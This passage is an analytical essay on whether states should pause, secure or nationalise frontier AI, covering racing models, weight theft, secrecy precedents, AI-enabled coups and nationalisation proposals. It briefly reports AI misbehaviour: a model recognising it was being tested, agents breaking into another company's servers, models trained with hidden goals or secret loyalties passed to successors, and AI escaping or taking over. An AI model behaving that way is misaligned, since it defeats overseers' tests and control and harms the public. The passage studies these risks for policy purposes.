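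A pause like Irving's would do little to help a government take control. The company would keep its researchers and chips, no agency would gain new powers, and other developers would keep advancing the frontier. The main weakness of such a pause is that it may be too short to do much for safety either.

Even AI companies that want a slowdown do not want to go first, because every week of delay gives competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

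### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a hardware-based pause of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run a finished model but restrict some of the operations that training requires. People could keep using existing AI, but training a successor would be impractical even with a very large number of these chips.

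A ten-year pause would give an exempt state more than enough time to catch up. A government three years behind would need to move at only 30% of the frontier's old speed. But an exemption would be harder to arrange under this proposal than under a training ban, from which legislators can exempt the military with one sentence. The Pentagon depends on the same few chip manufacturers as everyone else, so legislators would have to keep a production line open for training chips, and other countries would have a good chance of noticing.

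Existing chips are a bigger problem, because nearly all of the most useful ones can train models. A government that quietly kept some in use could continue training while nobody else could buy replacements. Its advantage would shrink as the chips wore out, but might last several years.

The proposal handles one of Bostrom's worries better than an ordinary pause would. If chips get 30% more powerful per dollar each year, a dollar will buy about 14 times as much computing after ten years. Companies that had kept buying training chips throughout an ordinary pause could use all of them as soon as it ended. Under this plan, both companies and the state would first have to build new chips.

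Holliday also says manufacturers could set up the chips to run only approved models. This would make it harder for anyone to use a dangerous model, but someone would have to approve the models. If a government did, it would have permanent power over which models people can use, and it could switch one off without sending a company a letter.

### Taking control without a pause

The United States has already shown that it can act against a frontier company while private development continues. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on the dangers of AI, welcomed the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model, though he thought the government had acted clumsily and for bad reasons (Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*). He thought they proved that the government can stop AI when it wants to. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, agreed that the technology industry had been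 naive to think it was untouchable, but called such selective and unstructured action "a small tyranny".

A law that sets out in advance who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long would give officials less freedom than they had in June. A carefully written pause law could therefore replace some of the government's improvised power with power that courts can review.

Fast progress can itself make a government takeover more likely. Most of the triggers the Cairo Review names, such as a foreign breakthrough, become more likely when models improve quickly. Aschenbrenner also assumed a race with no pause when he predicted a government project.

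Racing could concentrate power even if the government never intervened. Thezvi reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. If he is right, the leaders of one company might soon command such a system, unless the state seized it or nobody could control it. A pause would at least delay anyone gaining that much power.

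Grace would accept a good deal of bad regulation to avoid such an outcome, since she thinks stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little. Carlsmith also thinks the case for restraint is strong in principle, but he worries more about how governments would carry it out. He fears that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power, and that badly judged restraint would give authoritarian states an advantage. He wants to prepare now for stopping AI development, and to stop it if the evidence of danger grows. The preparations would include legal powers and ways to monitor chips, which a government could later use for purposes other than safety.

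## Would AI development be safer under the state?

People who want a state takeover on safety grounds expect a government to be more careful than companies racing one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares a US national project with light regulation like today's, and rates some risks lower under the project and others higher. The risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious users falls from high to low, since one project can guard its models more closely. The risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule rise from medium to high, and the risk of loss of control is high either way. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who would prefer an international halt, and other people could reasonably rate the risks differently.

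### Fewer competitors at home

A company that fears losing a race has a reason to do less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses its level of caution, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

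After that, only the winner's caution matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one version of the model, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With μ and *e* set to 1, if five teams all choose a caution of 0.5, each has a 20% chance of winning. If one team lowers its caution to 0.49, its chance rises to 21%. Winning is worth about 0.5 to it, because its AI would work half the time, so it gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Its risk of disaster also rises by 1 percentage point in the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Every team therefore cuts its caution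 until it reaches 0.2, where the gain no longer exceeds the loss and the winner causes a disaster 80% of the time.

With two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so the loss from the same cut is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The teams stop cutting at a caution of 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50%. Adding teams raises the risk here because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness.

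For *n* teams, the general result is

*s* = μ / (*en*),

or complete safety if μ is at least as large as *en*. A large μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, so cutting corners gains a team little.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ and *e* still at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
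|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the risk on average, but the risk varies widely. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's level of caution equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader can therefore be careful when it is far ahead, but takes almost no precautions when a rival is close behind.

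Even in the model, having fewer teams does not always reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that caution always slows a team down, although some safety work also makes a product more useful. It also assumes a single race with one winner. Its most useful lesson is that safety depends on both the number of competitors and how much each minds losing.

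### Why merging at home need not slow a race abroad

The United States has about four frontier companies, and China has at least five leading developers. If the US government merged the four American companies into one, the total would drop from nine teams to six. In the simplest version of the model, with μ and *e* set to 1, the risk of disaster would fall only from 89% to 83%.

If China merged its developers too, two teams would remain, but they might be more hostile, which could undo the benefit of merging. Nine companies that minded losing only moderately, with *e* at 0.1, would take full precautions, because *en* is only 0.9. Two national projects that each saw the other's victory as a catastrophe would have an *e* of 1 and a 50% risk of disaster. The real change in enmity would probably be smaller, since some of these companies already describe themselves as competing with China.

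*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It expects less racing between Western companies after a merger, though perhaps not much less, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, much of which a single project would lose. Rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

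### A longer lead to spend on safety

A country that is far ahead can stop to fix a dangerous model without falling behind. Merging the American companies' AI projects could lengthen the American lead by putting all their chips behind one project. Berg and Ho thought this would make large training runs happen about a year earlier. Forethought points out that speeding up now might reduce racing later, since the leader would have more time to pause.

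China might respond by merging its own companies or trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy, and it would have fewer independent teams trying new ideas.

Even a long lead makes development safer only if the leader is willing to slow down. Politicians who had justified a merger as the way to beat China might find it hard to explain a six-month halt. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it outlasted the race that justified it. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but by late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Work continued at full speed, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan,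 whereas an AI project might not take place during a war.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. She therefore wants a separate intelligence office to track rivals, with no stake in making them look close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, better intelligence calms a leader with a long lead but alarms one with a short lead.

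### Protecting the weights

The lead would be worth little if a rival stole the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND. Level 3 should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 should withstand attacks by the most capable states.

The companies are well short of level 5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns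 Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments and specialist help. She said they have not already fixed their security problems because they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. A company racing its competitors has a strong reason to put these measures off, while a state project could accept the delay more easily if its leaders were confident of their lead.

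Little of this requires the state to own or run the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require more security from them. IFP, a think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint to level 5. Forethought thinks companies might meet even very strict standards if their permission to sell AI depended on it.

A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more attractive target, and rivals might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. Suppose merging American developers into one project lengthens the country's lead from eight months to 12, but raises the chance of a theft that wipes out the lead from 20% to 50%. The expected lead then falls from 6.4 months to 6. These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a merger could lose the time it gained unless it also improved security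 enough to offset the greater threat.

Some knowledge leaks without any break-in. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. A state project that served only government users would largely stop this. Research ideas are harder to protect. RAND notes that, unlike weights, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

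### What the state's own secrets show

The Manhattan Project had military guards, vetted its staff and did not tell most of them its purpose. Soviet intelligence still had several sources at its main laboratory, Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who was 19, and the machinist David Greenglass. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two. American officials did not realise how much of their lead had gone. Three weeks after the test, which they had not yet confirmed, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

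A theft of weights could be worse, because a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model immediately, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could use what its spies had learned. But weights may be easier to protect than the knowledge Fuchs carried in his head, because they are very large files and a well-designed data centre can limit how much data leaves it.

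The F-35 fighter is a more recent example. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the designs. Private contractors built the plane for the government, which is close to the arrangement Aschenbrenner expects for AI. These cases make it hard to assume that government control would prevent the theft of AI secrets. They don't show that companies would guard secrets better than states, since we mostly hear about the failures.

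A sudden takeover would not create secure facilities either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* argues that developers must start now if they want the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, because facilities and specialised hardware take years to plan. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a design with one-way data links. The design is for data centres that run finished models, so it would not by itself protect the training of new ones.

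### Christiano's argument about slowing down

Security also affects whether a developer can risk stopping. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He expects AI to soon do much of the research on its own successors, making progress very fast just when the systems become hardest to control.

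Suppose that during this process a company sees its newest model behaving dangerously. It can stop and investigate if the model's weights are secure. But if China has stolen them, China can continue from the same point while the company pauses, so the company or its government may feel that it has to go on. Patel (2026) describes this danger in *Paul Christiano*, when introducing an interview with him. Christiano therefore wants the slowdown now, while the models are less dangerous.

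Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, makes the same case and adds that a security start-up, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. The break-in fell well short of stealing model weights, but a foreign intelligence service would have far more time and money than a start-up.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that a developer could introduce them in six to 12 months. If Christiano is right about how soon superintelligence could arrive, even level 3, which is not enough against China, might come too late.

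The argument depends on how much a thief could do with a stolen model. China is short of advanced chips, so it could run fewer copies, and its researchers would need time to learn how to improve the model. The United States might therefore keep part of its lead. But these obstacles would matter less if the stolen model could do most of the research itself.

Christiano's argument is a stronger reason for the state to impose strict security soon than to take over AI development, because a takeover would move staff and equipment around during the months when thieves had the most to gain.

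### Safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the United States government could make a single AI project less dangerous if it centralised development, but takes no position on whether it should. She wants the project's leaders to keep testing how hard the systems are to control, stay willing to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She also recommends seven safety features, most of which do not require a single project.

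| Feature | What it involves | Does it need a single state project? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Urgent warnings to leaders, a channel for dissent and protection for whistleblowers | No |
| Pause protocols | Fixed danger thresholds, and a right for any technical employee to stop a training run | No, but common thresholds are easier to keep |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to block training or internal use | No, if Congress gives a regulator that power |
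| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | No |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals and plans for crises | It needs a government, but not a merger |
| Verification project | Ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | No, and it could sit outside the project |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how far AI may speed up AI research | No |

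The pause protocols are the most detailed. A worried employee could stop a training run through a single duty officer. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final say. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Before each major stage, such as training a model or using it inside the project, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

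Her main argument for centralisation is that a single project could adopt one set of thresholds without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. Companies do worry about this, and she notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. But Congress could set the same thresholds for every American company by law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already sets binding safety rules for the country's nuclear power plants without owning them. Neither a law nor a single American project would bind Chinese developers.

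These features are demanding. Under the limit on automated research, if AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it. Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would have to expect pauses. A government that created the project to win a race might be tempted to drop the rules that slowed it most.

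### Secrecy and outside checks

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company published an account that other developers could learn from. A classified project might have told only a few officials. Forethought warns that if there were only one project, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice, and if it were secret, they would have less to examine. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) think AI's growing strategic value makes independent oversight more necessary.

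The government could replace some of these checks with internal ones. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a secret system created in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Staff who disagree with their managers are harder to protect. US law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, but an AI researcher with an early worry might struggle to prove one.

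American nuclear weapons work shows that, without outside checks, even a democratic government can secretly put its own citizens at risk. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine as part of an experiment in detecting Soviet plants. People living nearby did not learn of it until 1986. Between 1945 and 1947 government-funded doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium, in most cases without telling them what it was. An official memo of 1947 ordered that documents about such experiments stay secret because they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

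Nuclear weapons accidents also stayed partly hidden. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. An engineer at Sandia later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a major catastrophe. The public first read his assessment in 2013. Fuller disclosure might not have prevented the crash, but it would have let outsiders argue sooner about whether bombers should carry such weapons over the United States.

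This record also includes successes. In more than 80 years, no accident with a nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion. The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955, under strict rules and a technically expert central office, without a known reactor accident that harmed the public. The Soviet navy, also secret and state-run, had several fatal reactor accidents. Private companies also conceal dangers. In 2002 the Japanese electricity company TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years. State ownership therefore seems to matter less than whether someone with technical knowledge has the power to stop the work.

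Nuclear weapons programs are a better guide to how a state might conceal AI failures than to how well it could control AI. Officials running a secret AI project would have the same reasons to hide embarrassing failures. But engineers can calculate much of what a bomb will do, and they still make mistakes. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test was about two and a half times as powerful as they had expected, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. AI developers have no comparable physics to rely on, and an AI system, unlike a bomb, may behave differently when it detects a test.

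### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more extreme case. The government kept it secret and denied it existed, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had banned it. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the equipment without replacing it.

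Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The false story delayed proper treatment and persuaded some Western scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who found it plausible in the 1980s. After President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

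The filter mistake could have happened in any laboratory, secret or not, but secrecy made the consequences worse and kept other laboratories from learning what had gone wrong. An American AI project would face courts, journalists and elections that the Soviet programme did not, so a cover-up lasting 13 years is less likely. But the comparison may understate the danger of an AI accident. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, and the wind carried the spores away from most of the city. An AI system that escaped could copy itself, and the first hours of a cover-up might be the only time when outsiders could help to contain it.

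### Military goals

A state project would probably have military customers from the start. They would want models that find weaknesses in enemy networks, plan operations and never refuse lawful orders. Researchers would spend more time building dangerous abilities, and a model trained never to refuse its commanders would lack one safeguard against their misusing it.

Armed forces have a strong interest in keeping their weapons under control, since a weapon that ignores orders is useless or dangerous. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons also require realistic testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Both give a military project reasons to do alignment work that a company selling chatbots might neglect.

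Even under state control, safety can come second to military readiness. In the 1970s Bob Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia, began pressing the government to fit older nuclear weapons with better protection against fire and electrical faults. The air force kept one of the weapons that worried him, a short-range missile, on bombers ready for take-off until 1990. Peurifoy understood the danger, but the people who could act on his advice had other priorities. An AI project might have the same problem if its safety staff could only advise its commanders, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian board with binding power. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the civilian committee on the use of the bomb, but they were not full members and the committee did not have to follow their advice.

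### The people who understand the models

A takeover could also reduce safety by driving away staff. A new team might miss a warning sign in a model's behaviour that the old team would have recognised. Those who objected most to military work might leave first, and they would probably include some of the people most worried about safety. There is no direct evidence of this for AI. But a state project might attract safety researchers who dislike working for companies that are racing each other, especially if it offered them more compute and real authority to stop dangerous work.

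If a wave of departures slowed progress, safety researchers would have more time, provided that foreign rivals did not catch up. But the project might keep its engineers and lose its safety staff, which would make it more dangerous even if it slowed down.

Outside experts could not easily fill the gap. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a long list of publications does not qualify someone to judge a safety case. She suggests recruiting the project's overseers from the government's AI testing centre and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. These groups are small, and the project would want to hire from them too.

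## Who would gain power?

A state that prevented every accident and theft could still use frontier AI against its own citizens. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry weapons, collect taxes and keep power stations running. Those people can refuse, and their refusal has ended several attempts to seize power.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin was resisting a coup, and the coup soon collapsed. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them moved slowly, and a general later testified that he had not passed on an order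 to drag legislators out. Within three hours, parliament voted to end martial law.

Refusing a ruler's order doesn't stop it if the ruler can find someone else to carry it out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. With AI, a ruler could have as many replacements as the available chips can run.

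If AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs to carry out a plan, there are fewer chances for someone to stop it. Suppose a plan needs ten people, none of whom the ruler can replace, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If AI does the work of seven of them, the chance that the other three obey is 0.9³, or about 73%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the point, and real people influence one another. One person's refusal may encourage others to refuse, or an arrest may frighten them into obeying.

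### Three routes to a coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make this possible even in an established democracy. It describes three routes: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

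Openly loyal AI would obey a particular leader over the law or the institution it served. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where robots and autonomous weapons might one day replace most soldiers. Loyal AI in the civil service could also help a leader watch opponents, censor the press and punish critics without needing officials willing to do it.

A state programme would make this route easier because the person in charge would already command the army and the civil service. A private developer has to sell its model to the government first and can attach conditions, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. A chief executive could fill a company with AI workers loyal only to him, but he would not command an army at the start.

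A hidden loyalty is harder to guard against. A model might behave lawfully in every test while secretly favouring whoever arranged its training. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI projects. Once AI does most of the work of building AI, a chief executive could tell the company's models to pass the loyalty on to their successors without any engineer knowing. The armed forces might eventually buy one of those successors.

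State control could make hidden loyalties in AI models either less or more likely. Government inspectors with full access might catch a chief executive planting one, but they might also work for an official who wants it there. If every ministry used the same state model, tampering with it would compromise all of them, whereas a government with several suppliers would still have some systems it could trust.

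Oversight also depends on how much inspectors can examine. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. If a secret state project gave legislators' experts only a customer's access, they would be in the same position as the fourth team.

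Exclusive access to frontier AI gives a few people capabilities nobody else can match, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking. They could use these to gain influence step by step, until no one could resist them. Private companies already create some of this risk, since they have stronger models than the ones they sell. But a company that withholds its best model for long loses customers to competitors. A single state project would have no domestic competitors and might not need customers. A pause in AI development with an exemption for security work would have a similar effect.

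### A leader who will not leave

The head of government in a democracy could direct the only frontier AI project, lose an election and want to stay in office. After the 2020 election, the United States had a partial test of who can refuse a leader in such a situation. President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject some states' electoral votes. Both refused. Senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign if he put an ally who supported his claims about the election in charge of the department, and he did not.

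The table lists what the imaginary leader would need.

| What the leader needs | Who can refuse today | If AI did their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A different election result | Election officials | Counting software would follow whoever controlled it |
| Legal excuses | Government lawyers, who can resign | A model could write them in minutes |
| Information about opponents | Intelligence analysts, who can warn the press | A model could search private messages and tell nobody |
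| Control of the streets | Soldiers and police | Drones and robots would obey whoever held the command codes |
| Power, transport and payments during a strike | The workers who run them | Automated systems could keep many of them going |
| A working AI project | Researchers, who can stop work or reveal the plan | AI researchers would carry on |
| Acceptance by parliament and the courts | Legislators and judges | They could still refuse, but might have nobody to enforce their decisions |

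Legislators and judges would keep their jobs in this scenario but lose most of their power, because a court ruling has an effect only if police and other officials carry it out.

An American president can no longer give lawful orders once his term ends at noon on 20 January, and every soldier knows this. An AI system would stop obeying him then only if its designers had made it answer to the office rather than the person, and had given someone other than the president the authority to confirm who holds that office.

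Only some of what the right-hand column lists is possible in 2026. Models can search messages, draft legal opinions and do a growing share of AI research, but no army is known to have robots that could hold a capital city without soldiers. The leader would still need many people's help.

That could change without anyone planning a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects commanders to replace people with AI because it will be faster and perhaps cheaper, and because refusing to adopt it will look irresponsible. Each replacement might be sensible on its own. The paper also asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons could allow for the kind of human disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983, for instance, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm because he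 did not trust the system. The paper suggests that each country might be safer if it insisted that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons too.

### Could AI refuse instead?

If AI replaces people who can refuse orders, developers might train it to refuse some orders too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, points out that people normally reserve this kind of conscientious objection for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors.

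A trained refusal could be stronger than a human one, since a leader could not bribe or frighten a million copies of a model. But whoever holds the weights, as a state programme would, can retrain the model to remove the refusal from every copy at once, which nobody can do with soldiers' consciences. The September ruling against Anthropic may also let the Pentagon favour models with fewer refusals.

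At present, the company also decides which uses of power are illegitimate. For this reason, Lawfare objects to Anthropic calling its document for Claude a "constitution". A constitution limits a ruler to protect the ruled, while Anthropic wrote its document mainly for Claude to read. OpenAI's *Principles for national security partnerships* commit it to government work that avoids concentrating power and keeps human judgement and accountability. OpenAI describes them as an evolution of its earlier approach, and it could change them again. Such promises are useful while a company is independent enough to keep them, but a state that took over the company would not have to honour them.

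### The owners or the state?

People who want nationalisation usually start from the power that AI companies already have. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier call the concentration of power, wealth and control among technology oligarchs the most urgent risk from AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, according to figures cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

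The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues more bluntly in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a handful of untrustworthy owners control a weapon of mass destruction. He points to a senior Anthropic researcher who still works on AI despite putting the chance that it kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In his follow-up, he calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and says the owners should get no compensation for their companies.

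Ackerman's main example is a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He unfairly describes this as permission to kill up to 50, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. But the example is still important because it shows a company proposing how dangerous its own product would have to be before the state could stop it.

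In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a November 2025 article in Forever Wars, Ackerman describes how a takeover might work. He argues that only the state has enough power to match the industry's owners, and that their claim to be vital to national security can justify taking the industry from them. When investment collapses and the companies ask for a bailout, he says, the government could use the Defense Production Act to impose contracts that pay them almost nothing. He accepts that the act may not permit outright nationalisation, so he suggests restoring its old power to requisition property. He would also threaten to add judges to the Supreme Court if the Court stood in the way.

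His plan strengthens the presidency to weaken the oligarchs. He wants socialists to use what he calls the "sprawling growth of presidential authority", but whoever won the next election would inherit both that authority and the AI. Some supporters of public ownership share this worry. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that public ownership alone does not guarantee democracy and that elites could keep control of the technology.

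Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a milder form of nationalization. If investors abandoned the two companies, the government would turn their research teams into something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Data centres would become utilities, often under local or regional ownership. Schneier and Sanders hope that this system would be open and answer to the public instead of shareholders. Separating the data centres from the research would also mean that more people could refuse an order. But the existing national laboratories mostly belong to the Energy Department, whose head serves the president, so congressional oversight would not keep a similar AI laboratory from coming under the president's control.

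Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks even a small public stake in an AI company would let politicians pressure it, and that they would use this power to decide what models may say. He also thinks companies would put more effort into pleasing officials than into competing. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it, decided that the airlines had so much influence over the board that abolishing it was the best remedy.

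Thierer also cites recent evidence. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump. A government that puts this kind of pressure on companies might well try to influence a chatbot that millions of people consult about politics.

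The threats to broadcasters also show that ordinary regulators can abuse their powers, though, because those threats did not involve ownership. Thierer says less about companies that abuse theirs. He expects competition to restrain them, which is less reassuring when three companies supply most of a market. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and voters had no way to remove him for it.

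Voters can remove a government, and courts can hold it to duties that private companies don't have. The First Amendment, for example, limits the government but doesn't stop a private company from making its chatbot avoid certain political opinions. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the passenger railway Amtrak had to respect free speech, because the government had created it and appointed most of its board. The same might apply to a nationalised AI company, though the government could argue that the chatbot's answers are government speech, which it can shape as it likes.

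These protections depend on people obeying the voters and the courts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes elections as a way for people to keep a government's goals in line with their own, and warns that those in power can work against this by restricting what people may say or do. AI could help those in power more than it helps voters. A company can cut off customers, lobby and spread propaganda, but it cannot lawfully arrest anyone. A state already has police, prisons and an army, and a takeover would give it frontier AI as well.

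With models as capable as today's, it seems safer to keep AI companies separate from the government. The government can stop a company's release, as it did in June 2026, and a company can refuse the government's terms. A takeover would end the company's ability to refuse while leaving the government its power to use force. The case for separation is weaker if a private system becomes strong enough to overpower the state, because elections and courts would then no longer restrain its owner. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects that a few giant AI companies might either take over governments or be taken over by them.

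### One Western project or several?

In the Forethought paper, written before their work on coups, Hadshar and Davidson compared having one Western AGI project with having several. They were unsure how merging the projects would affect the race with China or the risk of theft. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, but could not say by how much.

Competing companies have to sell good models to many people soon and at a reasonable price, which gives the rest of society some of the same abilities. But a single project could keep its best models to itself. It would also be closer to the government, since the president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

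A government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby and invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt either measure would be enough. Companies have to share their models to survive competition, but a government that shared its models by choice could stop. They also ask what would make a very powerful project keep obeying the rules that limited it.

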